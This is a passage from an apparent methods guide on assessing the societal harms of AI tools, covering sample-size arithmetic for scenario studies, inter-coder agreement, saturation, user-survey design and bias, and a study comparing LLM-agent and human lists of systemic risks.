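The number of stories that mention an effect depends on the share of people who would write about it and on how many people the researchers asked. If that share is *p*, a randomly chosen writer leaves the effect out with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent writers all leave it out with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one mentions it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

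If 1% of people would write about an effect, the chance that it appears at least once is about 65% with 106 writers and about 95% with 300.

| Share who would write about the effect | Chance that 106 writers mention it | Writers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 99.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 65.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 2,995 |

A study the size of the chatbot study will find nearly every common concern and miss about a third of those that one person in a hundred would raise. This assumes that the sample is random, which a paid panel is not, and that coders catch every mention. If coders miss three mentions in ten, the chance of finding one of these rarer concerns falls from 65% to just over half.

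The share *p* also covers only what people choose to write about, and a short story has room for only a few effects. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) measured how much such limits matter in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, using 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic. The first ten complete lists contained 95% of the most commonly named items. When the researchers cut each list to three items, ten lists contained only 53%. An assessor could easily recover some of the missing effects by asking participants, after the story, to list any others they had considered.

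Researchers disagree about whether the formula suits thematic analysis. Fugard and Potts (2015) offered a quantitative tool for choosing sample sizes in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*. Braun and Clarke (2016) replied in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems* that the tool rests on flawed assumptions and imposes a quantitative logic on exploratory work. They are right about broad themes such as "what it means to be human", which exist only once a researcher has interpreted many passages together. But the formula works well enough for planning when the effects are specific, such as a character losing her job to a chatbot, because each story either includes such an effect or does not.

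Above all, a count measures how readily an effect comes to mind. The probability that the harm will occur is a different quantity, and it appears nowhere in the formula. In one of the sets that Weller and colleagues analysed, 99 people listed scary things, and 61% of them named the dark. Nobody would estimate the number of deaths from darkness on that basis. In the same way, if 60 of 100 stories mention fake news and one mentions a failed power grid, fake news is the more familiar worry, but either event could be the more likely one. (How far any sample can limit the probability of a rare harm is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

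### Whether coders agree

Counts also depend on who does the coding. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes two positions and advises researchers to choose one and keep to it. Reflexive thematic analysis relies on the researcher's interpretation, so measuring agreement between coders is inappropriate. Readers judge the work by its depth and by the record of how the researcher reached the themes. In codebook analysis, coders apply written definitions, and researchers measure how often the coders agree.

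*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written code changes, followed the codebook approach. Two coders independently examined 100 randomly chosen answers, combined their categories and wrote a rule for applying each one. They then coded the remaining answers separately and measured their agreement, and a third person decided the cases they could not resolve. Even so, the researchers used the themes to explain their other results, not to estimate how common each opinion was.

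Neither *Anticipating Impacts* nor the chatbot study reports a measure of agreement between coders. For *Anticipating Impacts*, whose main aim was to map possible effects, discussion among the authors may be enough. But one person coded three-quarters of the stories, and the other authors read only the passages that person had copied out, so they could correct a label but could not spot an effect the coder had missed. The lack of an agreement measure matters more in the chatbot study, because its regression treats each code as a measurement.

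The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which two coders agree. *Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks* (2025), for instance, reports 0.88 and cites 0.80 as the usual threshold. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) rejects percentages as a measure of reliability because they take no account of agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa does take account of it:

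κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders look for a rare harm in 100 stories. Each marks three stories, but they have only one in common. They agree on that story and on the 95 that neither marked, so *p*ₒ is 0.96. But *p*ₑ is 0.942, so kappa is only 0.31.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that kappa falls whenever one category dominates, so a low value need not mean poor coding. In this example, however, the coders disagreed about four of the five stories in which either of them saw the harm. An assessor looking for rare harms should go back to those four stories, whatever the overall percentage of agreement. For a first list of harms, it is safer to keep an effect that only one coder saw and mark it as disputed.

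### Saturation

Researchers often stop collecting texts at saturation, the point where new texts no longer add themes. *Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four meanings of the term, including one that concerns the development of a theory rather than the number of codes.

*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* offers a way to measure saturation. In its worked example, the first four interviews contain 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 together add seven new themes, which is 19% of 37. Interviews 6 and 7 together add four, or 11%. The researcher continues until a pair of interviews adds no more than 5%, which here means at most one new theme.

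Reaching saturation with few participants can be misleading, though. Weller and colleagues defined saturation as the point where one more person would add less than one new item. With complete lists, this took a median of 75 people, ranging from 15 to 194 depending on the topic. With three items per person, the median was only 16, because people gave the obvious answers, which soon ran out. The same can happen in scenario studies, since most stories contain only a few effects. Researchers also merge, expand and drop codes during the analysis, so the final list may differ from the one they used when they decided to stop collecting data.

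*(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) used simulations to show that the sample needed for saturation depends more on how likely each code is to appear than on how many codes there are, so a hundred common worries are easier to collect than ten rare ones. The simulations also showed that researchers reach saturation faster if they choose each new source for what they expect it to add. After the first hundred panel members, an assessor could recruit night nurses or court interpreters instead of a hundred more panel members. The drawback is that fewer codes appear more than once, so the researcher has fewer chances to confirm them.

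### Themes that only one writer mentions

In the chatbot study, one participant wrote that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion. Another expected the birth rate to fall because isolated users would have fewer children. In most of their sets, Weller and colleagues found a long tail of such items, each named by only one or two people.

A single mention gives almost no information about how widespread a concern is. One mention in 106 stories is compatible with a concern shared by anywhere from about one person in 4,000 to one in 20. Van Rijnsoever adds that a code seen only once may be truly rare, rare in that sample by coincidence, or an error. He recommends examining whether it is plausible, for example by using theory.

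An assessor should therefore judge a rare theme by its content. In the story about the birth rate, chatbots replace company, and people without company form fewer families. Demographers could test each step. If both hold, the effect would be large, even though the theme would be at the bottom of a ranking by number of mentions. Kieslich and colleagues recommend following up rare themes with the people they concern, and suggest asking faith groups how chatbots might affect religious practice.

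## Asking users what AI tools do to them and to others

Scenario writers describe effects that have not happened yet, but people who already use a tool can also report effects that have. A survey is the cheapest way to collect these reports. Many companies ask only for a satisfaction rating, such as one to five stars. That rating combines speed, price and accuracy into one number, and it comes from the user, who may be delighted with a result that harms someone else.

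An extended user-perception survey separates these things. Suppose a hospital has given its nurses a program that writes up patient notes. Its survey might include these invented questions.

| What it asks about | Example |
|---|---|
| Experienced harms | In the past four weeks, did you find an error in a note after you had filed it? |
| Effects on others | Has a colleague had to correct a note that the program wrote for you? |
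| Expected effects | If the hospital keeps the program for two years, what will happen to your own skill in writing notes? |
| Values | Would you accept a few more errors in return for more time with patients? |
| Anything else (open answer) | What has changed on your ward since the program arrived? |

Closed questions produce numbers that researchers can compare, but only for effects they thought of in advance. With an open question, a nurse could mention that patients have become reluctant to talk while an AI tool is listening, and researchers could code her answer as they would a story.

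The American standards institute NIST also gives questionnaires to people who test AI applications for it, but researchers need to repeat a survey to see slow changes. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *From Novelty to Normalisation*, put the same core statements to students and staff at Ulster University in February of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Over the two years, students' average rating of their experience with AI text tools rose by 0.39 points. Between 2025 and 2026, however, their agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.28, and their agreement that the university should restrict its use in coursework rose by 0.26.

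The study drew a new sample each year, so it cannot separate students who changed their minds from new students who arrived more sceptical. (The paper's stated total of 1,665 leaves out 358 responses from non-teaching staff; its groups add up to 2,023.) Following the same people would distinguish the two, but some drop out, and those who have given up on the tool may drop out first. Surveys are rarely even repeated. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI. One reported several rounds, and another compared answers from before and after the 2020 US elections.

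### Good and bad wordings of one item

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an office assistant's mistakes end up on other people's desks. Here are four ways to ask.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| How much do your colleagues benefit from the assistant's speed and accuracy? | It assumes a benefit and asks about two things at once. |
| Could the assistant's mistakes harm your colleagues? | Almost anything could, so a "yes" carries little information. |
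| Do your colleagues often have to correct the assistant's work? | "Often" may mean daily to one person and monthly to another. |
| In your last five working days, how many times did a colleague correct something the assistant wrote for you? (None / once / 2–5 times / more / don't know) | The respondent knows only about corrections that colleagues mentioned. |

The last version is the best because it asks about an event in a definite period and lets people say they don't know. Rewording can't fix its remaining fault, so the assessor would have to ask the colleagues a matching question.

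Some published surveys also ask about two things in one question. Gerard and colleagues asked students whether "AI is used in education for good and helpful reasons", although a reason can be good without the result being helpful. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether AI "is capable of thinking and being conscious". Someone who believes that AI thinks but is not conscious cannot answer accurately.

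A mismatch between question and conclusion is a more serious problem. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts, without explicit informed consent. 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners were opposed. Loakman and Lin discuss these answers largely as views on copyright, but the question did not mention copyright, and many respondents may have been thinking of their own privacy.

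### Particip-AI: comparing a use of AI with its absence

Most questionnaires about harm ask what a tool might do, and leave out what would happen without it. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, built a survey around that comparison. They recruited 300 American residents through Prolific, balanced across five ethnic groups and two age bands, and 295 responded. The median participant took 25 minutes. The survey had four steps:

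1. Participants read about "Tech-X", which resembles the generative AI of the time, and "Tech-X 10", an expert-level system five to ten years away. They listed tasks for each and chose the one task that AI would change most.
2. They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harms from misuse and the harms from failure. For each, they named the groups most affected and rated the size of the effect.
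3. They imagined that nobody ever developed this use, or that the law banned it, and went through the resulting harms and benefits in the same way.
4. They decided whether developers should build it, how confident they were, and how likely other people were to agree.

When participants thought about misuse, 35% described social or psychological effects such as manipulation, misinformation and mental harm, 33% described economic effects, and 17% described physical effects. The share describing physical effects rose to 30% when they thought about failure. Asking about misuse and failure separately therefore brought out different harms. Human extinction came up in 6% of the answers about misuse and 2% of those about failure, even though participants were discussing a task they had chosen themselves.

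Participants found it harder to imagine the harms of doing without AI, and 17% said there would be none. As for the benefits of doing without it, 26% expected people to depend less on technology and 18% expected them to keep their jobs.

In the end, 83% wanted developers to build the use they had chosen. Mun and colleagues used a regression to test which of the five ratings predicted whether people wanted the use built. A positive coefficient means that people who gave a higher rating were more in favour of building it.

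| Rating | Should developers build it? | The same answer, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of not developing | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Benefits of not developing | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Benefits of developing | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Harms from failure | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.18 |
| Harms from misuse | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |

What people thought they would lose if an AI use were not developed predicted their support for it better than the harms they feared from it. Mun and colleagues conclude that asking about non-development gives deeper insight than asking about development alone. For the yes-or-no choice, the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. Each of the top three estimates has a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0.41 and 0.17 is more convincing.

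These results don't show that thinking about a world without the tool changes anybody's mind. Of the participants who opposed their chosen use, 55% also thought that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14% of the whole sample, so a general dislike of AI could have produced both the ratings and the choice. The final question, as summarised in the published list, also reminded participants of the harms of not developing the use but not of the benefits of not developing it, which may have strengthened the first link. Researchers could test whether thinking about a world without the tool affects decisions by giving a random half of participants only the questions about development and comparing the two halves' decisions.

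The comparison is still worth copying because it shows what people disagree about. Two participants considered AI transport for disabled people, and both saw that disabled people would lose out without it. One opposed it because human workers would keep their jobs without it. The other supported it and saw only one advantage in doing without it, which was that no car could malfunction. If they had been asked only about harms, the supporter would have mentioned a malfunction, and the opponent might not have mentioned jobs.

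### Three recent surveys and why their results differ

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, one of AI experts and one of the US public. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected to be harmed, and a third were unsure.

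In a smaller study, Loakman and Lin compared the public with academics and industry professionals who work on AI. They found the same gap, but both groups were gloomier than in the larger one.

The largest study by an AI company is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of the chatbot. According to the journalist Rachel Sim, Claude asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each answer. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* gives the wording of the main question.

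| | McClain and colleagues | Loakman and Lin | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | August 2024 (public); August to October 2024 (experts) | 2025 | One week in December 2025 |
| Who answered | 5,410 US adults; 1,013 authors and presenters at AI conferences | 212 members of the public; 76 practitioners; mostly in Europe | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries |
| How researchers found them | Random home addresses (public); conference programmes (experts) | Email lists, social media, industry contacts and a site for exchanging survey answers | Open invitation to account holders |
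| Main question | AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years | "How do you perceive the impact of AI on society to change long-term", for example over ten years | "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" |
| Main result | Positive: 17% of the public, 56% of experts | Positive: 10% of the public, 33% of practitioners | Most common wish: professional excellence (19%) |

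According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, 81% of the interviewees said AI had already taken steps towards what they wanted. The difference from Pew's 17% sixteen months earlier does not show that opinion improved, because Anthropic asked users about their own wishes, while Pew asked the whole population about the country. Anthropic's "magic wand" question also presupposes that there is something good for AI to do. Tahaei and colleagues used a very similar question in their own survey, but then asked how the imagined system could put the respondent or someone else at risk.

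Both groups worked on AI, so the gap between Pew's experts and Loakman and Lin's practitioners needs a different explanation. With 76 practitioners, sampling error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the 23-point gap alone. Pew's experts all lived in the United States and had spoken or published at a conference, whereas most of the practitioners were European and some took the survey after seeing a post about it. Loakman and Lin also asked how AI's impact would *change*, so a pessimist who expected a terrible effect to become slightly less terrible could reasonably answer "positive". That wording should have made their results more positive than Pew's, yet they were less positive. The timing may also have mattered, because AI systems and the news about them changed a great deal between the two surveys.

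Loakman and Lin argue that Pew's reliance on a standing panel creates a substantial response bias. People who agree to take surveys regularly may be unusual, but Loakman and Lin's own recruitment is more exposed to response bias, because people who felt strongly about AI could seek out the survey and share it with friends. Also, 30% of their "public" respondents worked in technology, though the answers of this group did not differ significantly from the rest. Pew's numbers are a much better guide to how many Americans hold a given view, though they are more than two years old.

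The survey results are more consistent on which harms worry people. In Pew's data, 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI. Loakman and Lin's respondents also saw the most negative effects in information integrity, and inaccuracy was a leading worry in the scenarios about the news. An assessor can therefore rely more on the order of people's concerns than on any single percentage.

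A single scale from "positive" to "negative" also can't identify people who are both hopeful and afraid. Anthropic reported, in a passage that Sim quotes, that hope and alarm "coexist as tensions within each person" instead of dividing people into camps. Someone who has a job because of AI but fears it will take her son's job might choose the midpoint, as might someone who has never thought about AI. Separate questions about benefit and harm would distinguish them.

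### Who answers

Interviewing more people does not correct for bias in who agrees to be interviewed. Suppose a tool helps half its users and harms the other half, and 2% of the first group accept an invitation to an interview but only 1% of the second. About two-thirds of the interviews will come from people the tool helped, whether the company conducts 80 interviews or 80,000. The bias could equally run the other way if people the tool harmed are more willing to talk. With an open invitation, nobody can tell from the answers alone which group is overrepresented.

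Who is surveyed matters as much as what they say. Anthropic's interview study was designed to include only people with Claude accounts. When Anthropic later surveyed the general American public, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The questions differed, so this result does not contradict the interviews, but a company that heard only from its customers might never have learned that trust was so low.

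Pew's expert survey shows how much the gender mix of a sample can affect the result. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of those who answered were men. If half had been women, the same opinions would have produced a figure of about 50%. Pew weighted its public survey to match the population by gender, race, education and other factors. Nobody has reliable population figures for AI experts, so McClain and colleagues left the expert survey unweighted and say that it represents only the people who responded.

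Even a sample described as "representative" may not be reliable. Fourteen of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed claimed a sample representative of a country or its census. Most of the rest either used random sampling or did not report how they had sampled. As a warning, the review cites British health surveys that were considered nationally representative. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, but there was no such discrepancy for the majority group.

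Tahaei and colleagues also examined their own pilot survey, which they ran in July and August 2023 in Australia, Chile, Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Africa. They recruited 50 people in each country through Prolific and kept 282 of the 300 responses. They point out that they could have advertised the results as covering "six continents", although 50 English speakers with internet access represent Chile's population poorly.

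A company can do better at moderate cost. It has a list of everyone who has used its product, so it can draw a random sample of current and former users. It can pay them for their time and report the response rate of each group. It should invite extra people from small groups that a harm may affect most, then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of all users. Calling a few dozen people who did not reply would show whether their experience was different.

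### Wording, framing and what people have just read

Researchers often cannot see the faults in their own questions. In their pilot, Tahaei and colleagues wanted participants to recount a "story" they had heard about AI. When they tested the questions with people who knew the countries concerned, they learned that in Japan the word could suggest either a factual event or gossip. They also moved questions about personal background to the end so that these would not influence the earlier answers. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 38 reported no testing of the materials before data collection, though some of those teams may have tested their questions without saying so.

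Many critics fear that describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", distorts opinion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same content but with or without human-like language. Participants from the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading one version. Another group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained.

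The style of the language made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harms, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI will replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data favoured the hypothesis of no effect for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. This is more informative than a non-significant result because it is evidence that any immediate effect is small.

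Participants who read the articles about catastrophe rated AI's effect on society less favourably afterwards, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also appeared less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37), but the researchers asked different questions about this before and after the reading, in a fixed order, so part of the difference may come from the questions. Views on whether AI will replace human workers barely changed, even in this group.

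Survey designers should therefore worry more about the content of a briefing than about its verbs. A sentence on the dangers of AI before the first question may affect answers more than repeated uses of "thinks". However, the experiment varied the articles, not the survey items, so it does not justify loaded questions. It also measured effects in only one sitting, and years of hearing about machines that "understand" might still have an effect.

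The remedy for suspect wording is to test it. Before the survey, a few people from each intended group should answer aloud and explain what they took each question to mean. In the survey itself, random halves of the sample can get different wordings, just as writers can get different scenario tasks. If the results differ by 15 points, the assessor should report both. (Questions about very small probabilities have further problems, which come up later.)

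### What people say and what they do

Users often misjudge their own knowledge and habits. Loakman and Lin cite a 2020 Australian survey in which most participants understood AI well enough, even if they rated themselves as lacking knowledge. Yet Loakman and Lin screened their own practitioners by self-rating, excluding those who rated their general or technical knowledge below 3 out of 5. A few factual questions would have been a better check, since self-ratings can exclude experts who underrate themselves and let in beginners who overrate themselves.

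People also have reasons not to disclose how they use AI. Among respondents who used AI at work, 43% of the public and 55% of practitioners said in Loakman and Lin's anonymous survey that they did so without their employer's endorsement. If their employer had run the survey, many would probably have left this out, and the employer would have concluded that the tools posed no risk to its data.

Observing behaviour is safer than asking about it. Hou and colleagues tested whether participants had read the articles carefully instead of asking them, and 85 of 900 got fewer than seven of the nine questions right. With an AI tool, researchers can use the usage log, if users agree, to compare what users say about checking the tool's answers with how often they open the sources it cites. The log will not show why someone stopped checking, so the survey is still necessary. When no log exists, asking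 about the most recent occasion works better than asking what people "usually" do, because a single event is easier to remember and harder to idealise.

### Harms that users cannot notice

Even honest, attentive users can report only what they have seen. A rejected job applicant sees one rejection, not the pattern across thousands. Someone who believes a fabricated quotation is real will not list it as a harm. Environmental harm and the labour behind training data are also hard for users to see because they occur far from where people use the tools. In Particip-AI, environmental harm appeared in fewer than 2% of answers, and participants mentioned the labour behind training data less often than experts do.

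Users can report fewer errors even when the harm has not fallen. Suppose a tool gets ten in every hundred answers wrong. A new user checks half of the hundred answers and finds five errors. A year later she trusts the tool, checks a tenth and finds one. Her reports have dropped by 80% although the tool has not improved, and she now misses nine errors instead of five. A survey that asks about errors should therefore always ask how many answers the user checked.

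Assessors need other evidence for harms that users don't notice. Comparing the tool's decisions across groups can uncover discrimination, and having people work without the tool for a day can reveal lost skills. Surveys can then help show where to look. If many nurses say they would struggle to write notes without the tool, the hospital has good reason to test whether they can.

### People harmed who are not users

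A tool's users may be the people least likely to be harmed by it. For example, a landlord who screens tenants with AI can rate the tool highly, while the tenants it wrongly rejects never learn which tool was used.

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, took a useful step towards asking people about themselves and about others separately. In April 2026 they showed 200 American adults short descriptions of chatbots and robots that respond to people's social behaviour at home and in hospital. For each one, participants said whether they would seek it out for themselves, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. Participants supported the agents far more for others than for their own use.

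This gap has several possible causes. Mathur and colleagues note that people who would not seek out a service may not need it, so they asked about avoidance separately. Tolerance is another likely cause, since the third question covers only others *who want* the service. In one description, an agent alerts "you" when an elderly parent falls. The respondent is the son or daughter, but the agent has to watch the parent, and no question covered how the parent would feel about that. Participants were also told to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, so the ratings reveal little about fear of malfunction.

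Particip-AI goes further by asking which groups a use would harm most. But this still asks one person to speak for another, so the answers are best used to decide whom to survey next. If users name receptionists, the assessor should survey receptionists. Pew's sample of the general public includes people who never use AI, which makes it suitable for studying widespread harms. For a harm that affects one tenant in a thousand, even a sample of 5,410 people would include only a handful of those affected, and the assessor would do better to find them through tenants' associations or complaint records.

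Tahaei and colleagues also want affected communities to help choose and word the questions. They classify surveys as mere consultation because researchers learn from respondents, who seldom see the results and have no say in how they are used. Designing surveys with communities takes time and makes the surveys harder to compare across places, but it is worthwhile where outsiders don't know what to ask. A short set of common questions, followed by a section that each community writes itself, would preserve most of the comparability.

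### AI-written answers

Open answers are the most valuable part of an extended survey and the easiest to fake. In the six-country pilot, Tahaei and colleagues discarded 12 of 300 responses (4%) because they judged them to be AI-generated or copied from the internet, compared with about 12% of the on-topic stories in the two scenario studies. The lower rate doesn't show that the pilot's participants were more honest, because the researchers decided by discussion, without a detector, and the shorter answers gave them less to go on.

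Other common checks catch only crude cheating. Loakman and Lin looked for suspicious patterns in when responses arrived and found none, but a person who copies answers from a chatbot at a normal pace leaves no such pattern. Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "neutral", catch people who do not read the questions. Current AI agents read every question and can fill in a whole questionnaire, so a survey that relies on these checks alone may record a language model's views on AI tools instead of people's.

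Careful recruitment protects a survey better than trying to detect fake respondents afterward. Pew recruits its panel members by home address and has live interviewers survey some of them by telephone, which makes it hard for one person to pose as many. An assessor who has to use a commercial panel can interview a random subset by telephone or in person and compare their answers with the written ones. A theme that is common in the written answers but absent from the interviews needs further checking.

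Researchers now also use AI to analyse survey answers. Mun and colleagues had GPT-4 label three-quarters of their open-ended answers, after three of them had written the codes and labelled the first quarter by hand. On a test set, GPT-4's agreement with the human labels ranged from moderate for the benefits of a use (kappa 0.51) to high for the groups harmed (kappa 0.87).

Anthropic used Claude both to interview users and to classify their answers, after a trial in which, Anthropic reports, its interviewer spoke with 1,250 professionals. A company could hardly interview 80,000 people in a week without an AI interviewer. But the users were discussing the merits of AI with a product of the company surveying them, and some may have been more polite than they would have been to a stranger. Others may have confided more in a machine. Randomly assigning some users to a human interviewer from an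 outside organisation would measure the difference, and independent coders could check a sample of the transcripts.

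## Scenarios written by language models

Chatbot text spoils a study of what people think, but some researchers ask language models for scenarios because a model writes them faster and far more cheaply than a paid participant. They mainly have the model list harms that a tool could cause, or rewrite a story about a harm as though a remedy, such as a new law, were in force. Other researchers have models answer whole questionnaires in place of people.

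### The Futures Wheel

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared the harms that models list with those that people list. Both the models and the people used a Futures Wheel, an exercise Jerome Glenn described in 1972. Someone writes a development in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" The answers form a ring around the development. Asking the same question about each answer produces a second ring, and three rings are usually enough to reach the main knock-on effects.

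Suppose a hospital gives patients a chatbot to talk to at night. The patients ring for the nurse less often, so the hospital cuts the night shift, and then nobody is nearby when the chatbot misses the signs of a stroke. This chain of events is like the plot of a scenario without the characters, and it follows a harm further than most 300-word stories do.

A long list of consequences from the wheel is also weak evidence that a tool is dangerous, because small differences in how many answers participants give change its length a lot. Giving two answers to every question produces 14 consequences after three rounds, while giving three produces 39.

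### How the agents and the people made their lists

Fröhling and colleagues chose four uses of AI and graded each by its technology readiness level, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (in full operation):

- a chatbot companion that offers conversation and emotional support (level 9);
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science (level 7);
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative (level 5);
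- a "death app" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying (level 2, so far only a concept).

They picked these from 13 candidates, partly because each could plausibly produce systemic risks. Following the code of practice for the EU AI Act, they define systemic consequences as effects that can spread at scale and are significant for international markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

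The lists came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The team calls each copy of it an agent, although the copies have no autonomy and only follow instructions. One run had three steps:

1. Six agents each completed a three-round Futures Wheel without seeing the others' work. Their instructions described them as alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic about AI.
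2. Each agent labelled its own final consequences as risks, benefits or unclear.
3. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, compared the six lists of risks and removed duplicates.

The team ran this 30 times for each use. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. Classification reduced these to 32 and 58 risks, and removing duplicates left 27 and 47.

The classification step worked well. Three of the researchers labelled 75 consequences from one run, and the agents correctly identified all 25 that the researchers considered risks. Duplicate removal was much more lenient, because the instructions defined a duplicate as an item with "exactly the same meaning". The final list for the chatbot companion includes three separate risks that a human editor would probably have merged: a widespread decline in mental health, a global rise in mental health emergencies, and a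 significant deterioration in physical and mental health.

For comparison, the team recruited 84 people through Prolific, half laypeople and half experts with relevant jobs, such as teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot. Each person completed a wheel alone on screen. Twenty-four experts and 24 laypeople had no help. The other 18 experts and 18 laypeople could discuss ideas with an AI or press a button for suggested consequences. This second group did not cover the chatbot companion. The team then classified everyone's answers and removed duplicates as it had for the agents.

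### How many risks the agents produced

The article gives three different totals for the agents' risks: 110, 103 and 85. They fit together once the risks are divided by use.

| AI use | Agents' risks that experts rated | Judged systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 25 | 21 (84%) |
| AI toy | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Griefbot | 32 | 31 (97%) |
| Death app | 26 | 24 (92%) |
| Total | 110 | 103 (94%) |

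Experts rated 110 risks and judged 103 of them systemic. The team also showed the 85 risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app to a smaller group of specialists. An average griefbot run produced 47 unique risks, but the raters saw only 32. The team calls the lists representative but doesn't describe how it selected the risks.

People working alone produced fewer systemic risks, from 2 of 17 for experts on the griefbot to 7 of 7 for experts on the death app. With AI help, the share ranged from 24% for the griefbot to 63% for experts on the death app. (One passage gives the griefbot share as 43%, but the counts support 24%.)

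### What the raters thought

A panel of 170 experts rated the risks the agents produced, and a separate panel of 120 rated 89 risks that people produced. Neither panel was told where the risks came from. The panels included designers, developers, lawyers, healthcare professionals and people who make decisions about AI systems.

However, the wording often revealed whether an agent or a person had written a risk. For example, an agent wrote that "judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation", while a person wrote that "children will remain stupid". Each expert also saw risks from only one of the two sources, so any difference between the sources may partly reflect differences between the expert panels rather than between the risks.

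The table gives the average ratings in the order agents / people alone / people with AI. Every row except the first uses a scale from 1 to 5.

| | AI toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of "systemic" | 86% / 68% / 54% | 78% / 52% / 66% | 78% / 63% / 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 / 3.46 | 3.71 / 3.12 / 3.75 | 3.79 / 3.81 / 3.69 |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 / 3.26 | 3.68 / 3.40 / 3.45 | 3.78 / 3.54 / 3.47 |
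| Novelty | 2.88 / 3.11 / 2.75 | 2.95 / 2.78 / 2.89 | 2.88 / 2.98 / 2.84 |
| Must learn a lot first | 3.60 / 2.54 / 2.90 | 3.63 / 2.75 / 3.24 | 3.65 / 2.95 / 3.44 |
| Useful for policy | 3.73 / 3.85 / 3.65 | 4.03 / 3.16 / 3.80 | 3.96 / 3.80 / 3.69 |

These figures contradict the article's main text, which states that human-written risks scored between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and that raters found them more likely and more severe than the agents' risks. Raters actually found the agents' risks somewhat more severe for all three uses, and likelihood showed no consistent pattern. The gap in systemic risks is also smaller in these ratings than in the counts. For the griefbot, 97% of the agents' risks and 12% of the unaided experts' risks were counted as systemic, but individual raters answered "systemic" 78% of the time for the agents' risks and 52% for those of unaided people.

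Novelty ratings were about equal. The agents' averages were all just below 3, the neutral point between disagreeing and agreeing that a risk was new, although the article presents their risks as novel. Fröhling and colleagues concede elsewhere that models mostly rearrange what people have already anticipated.

The agents' advantage in usefulness ratings was clearest for the griefbot. For the toy, which is closer to ordinary experience, people working alone scored slightly higher. Raters also felt they would have to learn much more before they could work with the agents' risks. An organisation that saves money by generating a list may therefore spend some of the savings working out what the items mean.

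### The 19 risks that specialists added

Seven specialists, whom the team calls "domain leaders", reviewed the lists in interviews of 45 to 90 minutes. The title is generous, since four were doctoral candidates, but all had relevant experience. Two assessed the toy, three the griefbot and two the death app. (The article also reports that leaders judged 72% of the chatbot companion's risks systemic, although none of them was assigned to it.)

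The specialists disagreed considerably about the same lists. The three griefbot specialists judged 53%, 72% and 78% of the agents' risks systemic, and the two death app specialists judged 58% and 92% systemic. They rejected some risks because these applied to any AI system, and others because the technology could not plausibly cause them. One specialist doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion". Others objected to vague wording, to harms that affected only individual families and to supposed risks that looked like benefits.

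The specialists also found the lists broad and liked not having to start from a blank page. They then added 19 risks, six each for the toy and the griefbot and seven for the death app. Among them were the following:

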